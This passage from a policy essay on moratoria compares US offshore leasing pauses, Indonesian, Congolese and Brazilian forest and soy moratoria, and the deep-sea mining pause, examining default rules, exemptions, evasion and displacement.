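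A 2006 law allows a rough comparison. In it, Congress barred leasing in eastern Gulf of Mexico waters within 125 miles of Florida until June 30, 2022. Opponents would have had to pass another law to end the closure early, and it outlasted the riders by almost fourteen years. The need for a new law was not the only reason it lasted. The 2006 law was a compromise that also opened 5.8 million acres elsewhere in the Gulf, so the oil industry had something to lose from reopening the deal. Before the pause expired, President Trump extended it by withdrawing the same area from leasing until 2032.

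By May 2011 the government had held no lease sale in the areas that reopened when the riders ended, and it had removed a planned sale off Virginia from its schedule. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, which also led to a temporary suspension of some drilling, had made new offshore projects harder to defend. Even a legally open area is unavailable for leasing until the Interior Department includes it in a five-year program, so the end of the riders removed only one of several barriers.

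### Withdrawals without an end date

Presidents have since tried to make their withdrawals harder to undo by leaving out the end date. Obama did this for parts of the Arctic and Atlantic between 2014 and 2016, and Trump reversed most of those withdrawals in 2017. In January 2025 Biden indefinitely withdrew areas of the Atlantic, the Pacific, the Gulf and the northern Bering Sea, and Trump rescinded those withdrawals on the day he returned to office.

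The law allows a president to withdraw areas "from time to time" but does not say whether a president can reverse a withdrawal. In 2019 a federal court in Alaska ruled Trump's first reversal unlawful, reasoning that Congress had expressly granted a power of reversal in other laws and could have done the same here. An appeals court later set the ruling aside because Biden had restored the withdrawals, leaving nothing to decide.

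A federal court in Louisiana took the opposite view in October 2025. It held that officials can normally reconsider their own decisions unless Congress forbids it, and that Biden had exceeded his authority by trying to bind his successors indefinitely. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Illegally Blocked Oil Leasing in Gulf, Judge Rules* reports that the judge said the same of Obama's withdrawals. If higher courts agree, presidents would have to give their withdrawals an end date, and a successor could still cancel them before that date.

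The Alaska court had another chance to settle the question in August 2026, in a case about Trump's second reversal. *Trump's offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge* (Farah, 2026) reported that the court dismissed the case because the environmental groups suing had not shown imminent harm. The judge did not decide whether a president may reverse a withdrawal.

In July 2025, Congress reversed the default by requiring at least two offshore lease sales a year through 2039, so anyone who wants to stop them now needs the votes to change the law. But the law cannot make companies bid. In August 2026, at the third of 30 required sales in the Gulf, 12 companies bid on about 0.4% of the 81 million acres available, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026).

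Elsewhere, the old pause has partly survived as a planning choice. In November 2025, the Interior Department published a draft leasing program that proposes 34 more sales in the Gulf, off Alaska and off California. But BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* lists none in the Atlantic, off Washington and Oregon, or in the North Aleutian Basin, all of which the riders had covered at some point.

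### Choosing a default

| Pause | Term | Default rule | Who could block | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining under the 1991 Protocol | No end date; any consultative party may request a review from January 2048 | Continues | Any of the 26 original consultative parties can block an amendment, though others may then leave | Still in force |
| Western Gap buffer | Ten years, extended twice | Lapses | Either government could refuse an extension | Ended in July 2014, a day before a joint agreement took effect |
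| US offshore leasing riders | One year, renewed 26 times | Lapses | Either house of Congress could refuse a renewal, and the president could veto it | Lapsed in September 2008 |

A pause that continues by default is better protected against a sudden change of mood like the one in 2008. But people who are content with the pause have little reason to finish the research or agree on the rules that would end it. A pause that lapses by default gives them a deadline, but it also lets people who want the activity to resume win by stalling.

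A lapsing default therefore seems to suit cases in which the side that would lose from a lapse can act in time. The Western Gap fits this description. Mexico, which had more to lose, approved the 2012 agreement in about two months, while the United States took 22. Either delay could have other causes, and two countries are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the deadline would have helped Mexico less if the United States had refused to extend it.

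Some agreements mix the two defaults. The pause on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean extends automatically unless a party objects, so it continues if no one acts. In the example of ten governments, however, that rule would let one end a pause that the other nine wanted to keep.

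## Exemptions, evasion and displacement in three forest moratoria

A moratorium can stay in force for decades without stopping much. Its terms may exempt part of the activity, or people may evade the terms by breaking them. Displacement may also undo part of the gain when the activity moves elsewhere, as the cod boats did when they moved up the coast. The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Rewriting the terms can close an exemption, but it will not restrain a minister who ignores the existing terms. More policing will not stop a farmer who has moved to a region that the moratorium leaves out.

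The most common exemption lets people who already hold a permit, claim or concession carry on. Governments include it because canceling a permit can mean paying compensation, and because permit holders might otherwise fight the whole moratorium. When the United States closed land near the Grand Canyon to new uranium claims, for example, mines with valid older claims could still operate. Other exemptions depend on the purpose of the activity, such as the one that let whaling for scientific research continue.

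Modest gaps from exemptions, evasion and displacement can together remove most of a moratorium's effect, because they multiply. Suppose a moratorium covers 60% of the forest clearing in a country, stops 60% of the clearing it covers, and 60% of what it stops does not reappear elsewhere. The country then loses only about 22% less forest than it would have without the moratorium.

### What Indonesia's freeze left out

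In May 2010, Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing emissions from deforestation. In return, Indonesia agreed to a two-year freeze on new permits to exploit natural forest and peatland. The freeze was due to begin early in 2011, but The Jakarta Post (2011) reported that officials could not agree on what "natural forest" meant. A presidential task force wanted to include secondary forest, which people have already logged or disturbed. The moratorium that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono signed on May 20, 2011 covered only primary forest and peatland.

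An English translation of his instruction, in CIFOR's *Indonesia releases presidential instructions for logging moratorium* (2011), lists four exemptions:

- applications that the forestry minister had already approved in principle
- projects vital to national development, including geothermal energy, oil and gas, electricity, and land for rice and sugar cane
- extensions of existing licenses that were still valid
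- ecosystem restoration

The instruction directed ministers, governors and district heads to stop issuing licenses. Because it did not require companies to stop clearing, a company with a license from 2010 could keep felling primary forest inside the moratorium area. It set no penalty for officials who disobeyed.

*Reconciling Oil Palm Expansion and Climate Change Mitigation in Kalimantan, Indonesia* cites earlier research finding that only a quarter of the area on the moratorium map gained new legal protection. It also notes criticism that the moratorium exempted permits on more than 3.5 million hectares of carbon-rich forest and peat.

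Yudhoyono renewed the freeze once, and his successor, Joko Widodo, renewed it twice, each time for two years. Daemeter Consulting's *Extension to the moratorium on issuing new peatland and forest utilization license* translates one of these renewals, which contains the same exemptions for earlier approvals and national projects. On August 5, 2019, Widodo made the freeze permanent. It no longer needed renewal, but it was still a presidential instruction. In Tempo's *Jokowi Makes Moratorium on Forest Clearance Permanent*, a Greenpeace campaigner called this the weakest kind of legal instrument.

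The area under the moratorium also shrank, from 69.1 million hectares at the start to 66.1 million in 2019, according to government figures in Tempo. The instruction required officials to revise the moratorium map every six months, and they had done so 15 times by August 2019. Officials may have removed more than the net loss of 3 million hectares, because additions elsewhere would have offset some removals. Greenpeace found that officials had granted permits for palm oil, pulpwood, logging and mining on 1.6 million hectares of the original area.

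These revisions are hard to classify. District governments could legally reclassify a piece of forest, which took it off the map, and then license it to a company. But Aidenvironment's *Indonesia Moratoria Loopholes, Lack of Enforcement Fail to Stop Palm Oil-Linked Deforestation* (2021) reports allegations that the environment ministry changed the maps deliberately. If officials redrew the boundary in order to issue a license, they evaded the freeze lawfully.

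Sources disagree even on how much primary forest lies inside the boundary. The Jakarta Post (2019) gave 52.3 million hectares. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Indonesia’s moratorium on clearing forests and peatlands now permanent* put 8 million hectares, or 18% of the country's total, outside it, which implies only about 36 million inside. The two counts must use different definitions of primary forest, the issue that had delayed the freeze.

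### Two estimates of what it saved

The first estimate of the freeze's effect came from a simulation by Jonah Busch and colleagues (2015). They asked how much less forest Indonesia would have lost if the same rules had applied from 2000 to 2010, the decade before the freeze. They knew which licenses officials had issued in that period, so they could estimate how much clearing would not have happened without those licenses. They found that emissions from deforestation and peat would have been 2.5% to 7.2% lower.

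The figure was so small because most of the emissions came from land that the freeze did not target, as Busch explained in a summary for the Center for Global Development, the think tank where he worked.

| Source of Indonesia's deforestation emissions, 2000–2010 | Share | Targeted by the freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Land outside concessions and protected areas | 59% | No |
| Concessions granted before 2000 | 21% | No |
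| Primary forest and peat in newer concessions | 15% | Yes |
| Secondary forest in newer concessions | 4% | No |
| Protected areas | 2% | No |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Even if the freeze had prevented all the clearing it targeted, emissions would have fallen by at most 15%. The estimated reduction is smaller because land without a license also loses forest.

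The dispute over secondary forest therefore mattered less than the exemption for older concessions, which accounted for five times the emissions. Land outside any concession, where a freeze on licenses has no effect, mattered more than either. Busch and colleagues calculated that a carbon price of $3.30 to $19.45 a ton could have reduced emissions as much as the freeze, because it would have applied to all of this land.

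The simulation assumed that officials fully complied, and it left out any rush for licenses before the freeze. Busch and colleagues projected that emissions during the first four years of the actual freeze would have been 1.0% to 2.7% higher without it. They expected the savings to compound, because refusing a license prevents clearing in every year that the company would have used it. Extending the freeze from four years to ten would have increased the savings sixfold, so a single two-year term would have ended before most of the benefit arrived.

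Busch told Mongabay's *Indonesia’s moratorium not enough to achieve emissions reduction target* (2015) that measuring the real effect would be harder, because nobody knew where officials would have granted licenses after 2011. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, got around this problem by comparing similar pieces of land:

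1. They divided Indonesia's forest into squares of 144 hectares. They set aside protected areas, existing concessions and land above 1,000 meters, where oil palm does not grow.
2. They matched squares inside the 2011 moratorium boundary with squares outside it that had similar slopes, distances to roads and cities, and histories of forest loss.
3. They compared how much forest the two groups lost after 2011.
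4. Because the groups had been on slightly different paths before 2011, they subtracted that earlier difference as well.

By 2018, the freeze had saved between 0.7 and 0.9 hectares of forest in each square, or at most 0.65% of the square's area. Across the whole moratorium area, it had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land. It had no measurable effect on peatland, where clearing releases the most carbon.

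The calculation uses the 2011 boundary throughout, although officials kept moving it. Using each new map instead would have excluded forest that officials removed from the moratorium and then licensed, making the freeze look more effective than it was.

Greenpeace's *One million hectares of forest burned inside forests moratorium area* (2019) counted 1.2 million hectares of forest lost inside the moratorium area in seven years. This is consistent with the finding of Groom and colleagues, since more forest might have been lost without the moratorium. If both figures are right, the moratorium saved about one hectare for every eight to ten lost inside the moratorium area.

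Norway based its payment on a weaker comparison. The two governments compared deforestation in 2017 with the average for 2006 to 2016, and Norway agreed to pay $56.2 million for the resulting estimate of 11.2 million tons of avoided emissions. But fires, weather and crop prices can push a single year below the average. Groom and colleagues estimated an average annual saving of 10.4 to 13.0 million tons. The official figure falls within that range, though this may be a coincidence. At Norway's price of $5 a ton, the savings through 2018 were worth at least $339 million, so the freeze was cheap for what it achieved. However, it provided only 3% to 4% of the cuts that Indonesia had promised for 2030. Indonesia ended the partnership in 2021, partly because Norway had been slow to pay.

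Groom and colleagues also looked for displacement by comparing forest loss just inside and just outside the boundary each year from 2005 to 2018. They found no significant shift after 2011, but the freeze had stopped so little clearing that there was not much to displace. They considered whether the effect was small because the land on the map was mostly too remote to attract companies or because clearing went on largely unchecked. They thought the second more likely, since forest cover was falling everywhere.

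### Rice and sugar

The exemption for national projects has since become more important. President Prabowo Subianto's government is converting millions of hectares into food and biofuel plantations, including rice and sugar estates in South Papua that would cover about two million hectares, most of it swamp forest. *Next steps unclear after Indonesia’s pledge to stop clearing forests* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an estimate by the Indonesian think tank Auriga Nusantara that the country lost 433,751 hectares of forest in 2025, 66% more than the year before. At the 2025 rate, Indonesia loses as much forest in three or four months as the freeze saved in seven years. Food and energy programs accounted for more than 78,000 hectares of the 2025 loss.

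On October 6, 2026, senior officials announced that the government saw no need to expand rice into forest areas and would use degraded land for future food and biofuel crops. By November 17, a company had cleared another 2,633 hectares in a South Papua sugar concession, according to satellite analysis by the campaign group Mighty Earth. About 96% of the cleared land had been forest.

A Forestry Ministry spokesman said in October that the pledge could not mean all activities would stop automatically (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Papua forest clearing tests Indonesia's deforestation pledge*). In late November he left it to other ministries to explain what would happen to concessions already granted. The ten sugar concessions in the area cover about 560,000 hectares. Exempting them would leave out an area almost four times the highest estimate of what the freeze saved. Fifteen years after the first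 freeze, Indonesia still has not settled how a pause should treat companies that already hold permits.

### The palm-oil review

Indonesia tried once to deal with existing permits. On September 19, 2018, Widodo suspended new palm-oil licenses in forest areas for three years and ordered officials to review the licenses companies already held. Existing permits were the largest exemption from the earlier freeze that a licensing authority could act on, and a complete review could have reduced that exemption.

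Local governments largely ignored the instruction. The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that in the first year, only 6 of 25 provinces and 8 of 247 regencies and cities had responded, and that the national government had not published the progress reports due every six months. The agency's *Job not yet done*, published shortly before the pause ended, named West Papua as the only province to have finished its review. Officials there found that up to 14 companies were breaking the law, and began revoking permits covering 267,857 hectares, two-thirds of it forest. The review could evidently produce results where officials carried it out, but the instruction came with no clear targets or budget.

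The pause lapsed on September 19, 2021, three years after it began. Widodo told Reuters that he considered it permanent, because he had ordered officials to write it into a 2020 law on job creation. In BusinessLIVE's *Indonesia gives nod for new palm plantation permits* (2021), the legal scholar Ahmad Redi disagreed. He pointed out that the law contained no ban on new permits and required officials to process every application within five days. The environment minister said her office would not process new applications, but a company she turned down could have challenged the refusal.

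During the pause, the authorities found nearly 3.4 million hectares of oil palm in areas reserved for forest. The government used this information partly to legalize the plantations through the 2020 law, which offered their owners a way to make them legal. That may have been a reasonable settlement for farmers who had planted years earlier, but it also gave companies a reason to expect that future illegal plantations would be forgiven too.

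### Congo's ministers and their own moratorium

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has most of the world's second-largest rainforest, halted new logging concessions in 2002. Greenpeace says the aim was to fight corruption in the industry. Unlike Indonesia, which exempted earlier licenses, the Congolese government issued a decree in 2005 that required holders of such licenses to submit to a legal review. In 2009, a commission that had examined 156 old titles initially approved only 65.

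The moratorium was weak because the ministers it bound had the power to grant concessions and kept granting them. In 2016, Greenpeace obtained contracts for three concessions that the environment minister had signed the year before. According to Greenpeace's account, published by Blue and Green Tomorrow, the next minister let the work of setting up these concessions continue while preparing to lift the moratorium. Officials seem to have acted as if the moratorium had already ended.

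State auditors finished a review of the logging sector in May 2021, but the environment ministry did not publish it until about April 1, 2022. The auditors found that six successive ministers had illegally allocated at least 18 concessions, according to Climate Home News' *DR Congo audit exposes ‘lawless’ logging sector, implicating six former ministers*. The ministry released the audit only because foreign donors had made its publication the first condition for a $500 million forest fund. The donors had agreed to the fund through the Central African Forest Initiative at the climate summit of November 2021, before they could read the audit.

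That agreement also allowed Congo to end the moratorium. Earlier in 2021, the environment minister, Eve Bazaiba, had announced a plan to lift it. She told National Geographic that stronger, permanent rules would replace it and that the government would not hand out concessions to just anyone. A Greenpeace Africa campaigner warned in Mongabay's *DRC environment minister panned for allegedly facilitating illegal concessions* (2021) that lifting the moratorium would endanger 70 million hectares of forest.

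The dispute over illegal concessions then delayed the plan to end the moratorium. President Félix Tshisekedi ordered the suspension of dubious contracts in October 2021, and Bazaiba suspended six that December. When the audit came out, she suspended the contracts it had found illegal and set up a commission to check the findings and cancel the contracts it confirmed were illegal. Two campaign groups asked for the moratorium to be extended indefinitely, in Rainforest Foundation UK's *DRC national logging moratorium must be extended indefinitely following damning audit* (2022). The moratorium was apparently still in force in October 2024, more than three years after the decision to end it, when the Environmental Investigation Agency's *DRC's Logging Industry Marred by Systemic Illegalities, New Findings Show* (2024) warned of its "possible lifting".

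The moratorium may have discouraged companies from seeking some concessions. The auditors counted those that ministers granted illegally, but nobody can count those that companies never sought. Eighteen in two decades could be far fewer than Congo would have granted otherwise, though no study comparable to that of Groom and colleagues has measured the difference. The moratorium also gave the auditors a clear rule to apply, since the date alone made any new concession after 2002 suspect. But a rule will usually fail if the only people responsible for enforcing it are the ones breaking it, and in Congo others became involved only with foreign funding.

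### How soy traders enforced a pause

In July 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign customers, the main companies that buy soy in Brazil agreed to a two-year moratorium on buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. They renewed it several times and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

The companies enforced the agreement when they bought soy. Brazil's space agency already used satellites to map each year's forest clearing. Analysts working for the agreement checked whether soy was growing on the new clearings and matched the fields to farms. The companies refused to buy from farms on the resulting list, so a farmer who broke the agreement without breaking any law would still have trouble selling the crop. Outside auditors checked the companies' purchases.

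The agreement also exempted soy from land that farmers had cleared before July 2006. The companies later moved this date to July 2008, which exempted two more years of clearing. Unlike the exemption in Indonesia, this one covered only land that had already lost its forest, so it did not permit further clearing.

Holly Gibbs and colleagues found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of new soy land in the Amazon came from clearing forest. By 2014, this had fallen to about 1%. Farmers kept planting more soy, but on pasture and other land that was already open.

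The Brazilian government's tighter enforcement in the same years also contributed to this fall. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing land suitable for soy with land that was not, in the Amazon and the neighboring Cerrado savanna, before and after the agreement. They estimated that the moratorium prevented about 1.8 million hectares of deforestation (± 0.9 million) in its first decade, and concluded that it had depended on public property registers and government monitoring. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, reports on a July 2026 study in *Science* that estimated a 35% reduction in deforestation in at-risk areas over the same decade, with no loss of productivity.

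Even the low end of Heilmayr's range is six times the highest estimate for Indonesia's freeze, though it covers ten years instead of seven. This is surprising, given that the soy moratorium was a voluntary agreement and Indonesia's freeze was a presidential order. The most likely explanation is that the soy traders withheld a market every farmer needed, regardless of his paperwork, whereas Indonesia's officials withheld only new licenses, which did not affect anyone who already had one or had never applied.

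### Where the clearing may have gone

The agreement covered one crop in one region, so farmers could get around it in several ways. It applied only to the part of a farm where soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the same property for another use. Gibbs and colleagues identified at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but the traders had excluded only 115. Soy farmers could also take over pasture, and the displaced ranchers could then clear forest. Satellite images would show no soy on the newly cleared land, so the traders would have no reason to object.

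The most disputed possible displacement is to the Cerrado, a huge savanna where soy was already expanding and the agreement did not apply. Gibbs and colleagues found that 11% to 23% of new soy land there came from native vegetation each year between 2007 and 2013. Clearing for soy therefore continued there, but the figures don't prove that the moratorium caused it. Land in the Cerrado was cheaper to clear legally because Brazilian law protected less of each farm, and high soy prices would have drawn farmers there anyway.

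The answer also affects the estimate of how much the moratorium saved in the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues used the Cerrado as part of their comparison. If farmers who would have cleared land in the Amazon went there instead, the estimate of 1.8 million hectares is too high, just as the displaced boats distorted the comparison in the cod example. The area saved in Brazil as a whole would be smaller still.

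Displacement probably did not cancel the whole gain, because farmers could expand onto the Amazon's plentiful open pasture. Environmental groups and some retailers asked for the agreement to cover the Cerrado too, which was the obvious way to close the gap, but they did not succeed. The traders would have had to give up far more soy there than they did in the Amazon.

### How the soy moratorium ended

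Farmers had a strong objection to the moratorium. Brazilian law requires a landowner in the Amazon to preserve 80% of a property and allows the clearing of the other 20%, but the moratorium allowed no clearing at all. Farmers complained that a group of companies had overridden the national forest law without a vote.

Their allies attacked the agreement in two ways, first through competition law. In August 2025, investigators at Cade, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the trade associations and about 30 companies over a possible buyers' cartel and ordered them to suspend the agreement. A federal court blocked the order within days. In September, Cade's tribunal postponed the suspension to January 1, 2026, and in November a Supreme Court justice halted all proceedings on the moratorium until the court could rule.

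The other attack was a tax law. In 2024, Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, voted to take tax incentives away from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law. After a delay in the Supreme Court, the law took effect at the start of 2026. Other states passed similar laws. Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, put the amount involved at 4.7 billion reais. Major traders left the moratorium in January 2026.

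The timing suggests that the tax law mattered more than the competition case, which was on hold when they left. The case may still have made them less willing to stay, since they could have been fined for belonging to an agreement that was about to cost them their tax incentives.

On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws against it were constitutional. Companies may therefore make such an agreement, but a state may penalize them for it. The court also ended every pending case on the subject, including Cade's, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). The companies' trade association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. The study in *Science* estimated that the moratorium's end could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next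 decade. That is most of the area that Heilmayr and colleagues think the moratorium saved in its first decade.

### Pauses among competitors

A single company that stops buying from newly cleared land achieves little. If ten traders each buy a tenth of the crop and one refuses, the farmer still has nine customers, and the company that refused loses business to its rivals. The soy moratorium worked because the main buyers refused together. But competition authorities look for joint refusals to deal when they investigate cartels, and the refusal alone doesn't show whether the companies want to save a forest or push down the price of soy. The list of excluded farms raises the same problem, because enforcing the agreement required rivals to share information about their suppliers.

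Members of such a pause can also leave whenever they like. The soy moratorium had continued by default since 2016. Continuing by default protects Antarctica's mining ban if governments change their minds, but it gave the soy agreement little protection because any company could withdraw without a vote by the others. Once the largest traders had left, those that stayed would have borne the cost of refusing soy that their rivals could buy.

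Brazil's national government endorsed the moratorium but never made it law, so farmers in Mato Grosso could persuade their state to penalize it. A law with the same cutoff date would have bound every buyer and left Cade with no cartel to investigate, but it would have needed a majority in a Congress where farmers are well represented. Without such a law, companies that want to pause together, as some proposals ask AI companies to do, would be safer with a formal exemption from competition law before they start. The soy traders operated for almost twenty years without an exemption, and the lack of one became a serious problem only after their opponents had gained enough political support to exploit it.

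## Who takes part: deep-sea mining and Arctic fishing

The soy moratorium held only while the largest buyers all belonged to it. Getting everyone who matters to join is harder in international waters, where a country that never agreed to a pause can usually ignore it. A pause there can still hold if outsiders have no reason to start or need something the participants control. Since 1969, governments have tried to keep companies from mining the deep seabed until there are rules for it. In November 2026, one company was waiting for an American permit to go ahead without them. In the central Arctic Ocean, the countries most likely to fish all agreed in 2018 to wait, and nobody has started fishing there.

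### The 1969 resolution

Parts of the deep seabed hold loose lumps of rock called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that lies outside any country's jurisdiction.

On December 15, 1969, the UN General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit the international seabed until governments had set up a regime for it, and that nobody should recognize a claim to any part of that seabed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, 1969). Developing countries led the campaign for it, and industrialized countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, opposed it. The resolution was not binding, and most of the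 countries best able to build mining ships had voted against it.

The pause was to last until an international regime was created. Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron (2025) note in *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?* that one could argue this has still not happened, because the rules for mining remain unfinished.

In 1980 the U.S. Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as a stopgap until governments concluded a treaty. The act lets American companies apply to the federal government for licenses to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it, but it barred commercial recovery until January 1, 1988.

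Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. It made the international seabed the "common heritage" of humankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage it. Industrialized countries objected to the mining provisions, so in 1994 governments changed them in a separate agreement. Most of the objectors then joined, and the Authority now has more than 170 members, but the United States is still not a member.

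The American waiting period ended in 1988, but nobody began mining, and companies left the legal route under American law almost unused for more than three decades. The lack of mining since 1969 is therefore poor evidence that the resolution restrained anyone. High costs and uncertain legal title probably did more to prevent mining.

### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement protects companies that want to mine against endless delay. Each company needs a member state to sponsor it, and the sponsor can start a clock:

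1. The sponsoring state notifies the Authority that its company intends to apply for approval to mine.
2. The Authority's Council, which has 36 members, must finish the mining regulations within two years.
3. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application, relying on the treaties and any provisional rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Council can refuse at the last step. The word "consider" suggests that it can, but "approve" suggests that it must agree. Singh and colleagues cite a legal opinion that an incomplete set of regulations is unlikely to satisfy the convention, even after the two years.

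The voting rules also favor the applicant. If the Authority's technical commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. Three of those groups have four members each, so two countries in any one of them could block a rejection. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application passes.

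Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave notice in 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline for finishing the regulations. Missing the deadline had no immediate effect, because the third step requires a pending application and NORI had not applied to mine. That month the Council stated in the preambles to two decisions that commercial mining should not take place without regulations.

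Singh and colleagues say the result is arguably a de facto moratorium. No vote established it, and it has no end date or review. It depends on the regulations being unfinished, and the two-year rule was written to keep unfinished regulations from blocking applicants forever.

### Forty-six governments

In August 2024, Singh and colleagues counted 25 countries that wanted a "precautionary pause", six that wanted a moratorium, and one, France, that wanted a ban. By the end of July 2026 the total had reached 46, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That equals about a quarter of the Authority's membership.

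These governments do not all want the same thing to happen before mining starts. The conditions that supporters of a pause have put forward include:

- enough knowledge of deep-sea life to say how much harm is tolerable
- baseline surveys, so that inspectors can measure damage against them
- complete regulations, with a body able to enforce them
- an agreed way to share the profits among all countries
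- a study of alternatives, such as recycling metals

A country that cares mainly about profit-sharing could leave the coalition once the Authority settles that issue, even if biologists still know little about the seabed. Singh and colleagues warn that the coalition might break up in this way. They also point out that none of its governments has asked the Authority to stop writing regulations, and that several of them lead the Authority's working groups.

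They have had little success turning the de facto pause into a formal one. In 2023, five members asked the Assembly, where every member has a seat, to debate a "precautionary recess", but a few others blocked the debate on procedural grounds. The next year, nine members got a related item onto the agenda, but the Assembly could not agree on it. In July 2026, Vanuatu proposed a process for identifying the most important gaps in knowledge and considering whether the evidence was adequate. This could make "enough science" a condition that outsiders can check. Delegates did not reach consensus on the proposal either, though they agreed to keep discussing it.

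A campaign for a moratorium can affect the rules even if it fails. Governments at the UN rejected a moratorium on bottom trawling in 2006, but then adopted resolutions requiring regional fishing bodies to protect vulnerable seabed ecosystems. Singh and colleagues report that these resolutions reduced some of the harm from trawling.

### The case for waiting and the reply

The environmental case for a pause fits the theory of option value fairly well. Biologists expect mining to destroy habitat and species, some of it irreversibly, and many of the animals are new to science. Researchers can learn a good deal about them without mining, and companies can still extract the metals later.

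Supporters also cite the convention, which requires effective protection of the marine environment and requires the Council to rule out areas where substantial evidence indicates a risk of serious harm. A group of barristers concluded in 2023 that the convention requires a pause until governments can meet these duties.

Defenders of mining reply that the convention is based on the assumption that mining will happen. One article calls for "the development of the resources", and under the 1994 agreement companies are expected to move on to mining after exploring for 15 years. NORI has held its exploration contract since 2011. A company in that position can reasonably say that it paid for surveys because governments had told it mining would follow.

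Singh and colleagues answer that governments could protect these companies by extending their contracts, which the 1994 agreement allows for up to five years at a time. The Council did this for NORI and two other contractors in July 2026. An extension preserves a company's priority but does not compensate investors for the delay.

Supporters of mining also doubt that the conditions will ever be met to everyone's satisfaction. At the July 2026 session, China objected to indefinitely expanding the list of standards that must be ready before the first application. Opus Oceani, an observer group, told the Assembly that science is never certain. Pakistan replied that this did not make science unimportant, which is true but leaves open how much evidence a company would need.

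The delay may also be slowing the research, which is a more awkward problem for advocates of waiting. Exploration companies do much of the surveying. The chair of the technical commission, Sissel Eriksen, reported in July that many of them had spent far less than projected and blamed the lack of mining regulations. Companies have an interest in saying so, and some may have run short of money. But if they are right, data collection will slow the longer a pause lasts, as long as it relies on prospective miners for its data. Public funding for the surveys would reduce this problem.

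### The American route

In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek approval to mine under the 1980 act. On April 24, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up licenses and permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States has long maintained that any country that has not accepted the convention's limits is free to mine the international seabed.

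The American process moved forward during 2026 while the Authority was still negotiating:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced that the US ocean agency, NOAA, had found its exploration application in "substantial compliance" |
| July | The United States told the Authority's Council that it had not approved any application |
| September 30 | Conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application |
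| November 9 | The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on an exploration license and a commercial recovery permit |

*NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports the June announcement, and *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports the November one. Certification is a step before a license. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), published by the Center for Biological Diversity, the groups that sued say NOAA failed to release the environmental studies and other documents the public needed to comment. The United States says its system has strong environmental and transparency standards.

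The government also awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals in American federal waters. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Even a binding pause on the international seabed would not cover these leases, because the Authority has no jurisdiction in federal waters.

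### What the Authority could do about it

The whaling states that opted out of their commission's suspension were members of the commission, but the United States does not belong to the Authority. The Authority has therefore tried to use its contracts with the companies instead. In January 2026, Carvalho asked all 21 exploration contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, which include accepting the Authority's control over seabed activities. All of them said no, and two said the request was unlawful.

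In May, NORI and its sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, asked an international tribunal to suspend the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes their cases as the first contentious proceedings brought before the tribunal's seabed chamber. On July 18 the chamber ordered the Authority to give the companies more information about the procedure behind the inquiry, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It has not yet decided the main case.

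Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and several said the extension would not limit any later penalty. The Council had little room to refuse, because the 1994 agreement requires an extension if a company has tried in good faith to follow its plan but could not get ready to mine for reasons beyond its control. Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith, saying that The Metals Company's American application used data NORI had collected under its contract with the Authority.

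The American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority has reserved for its own planned mining arm, which is meant to let developing countries take part. In July, members disagreed about whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention, and they put the question off to 2027.

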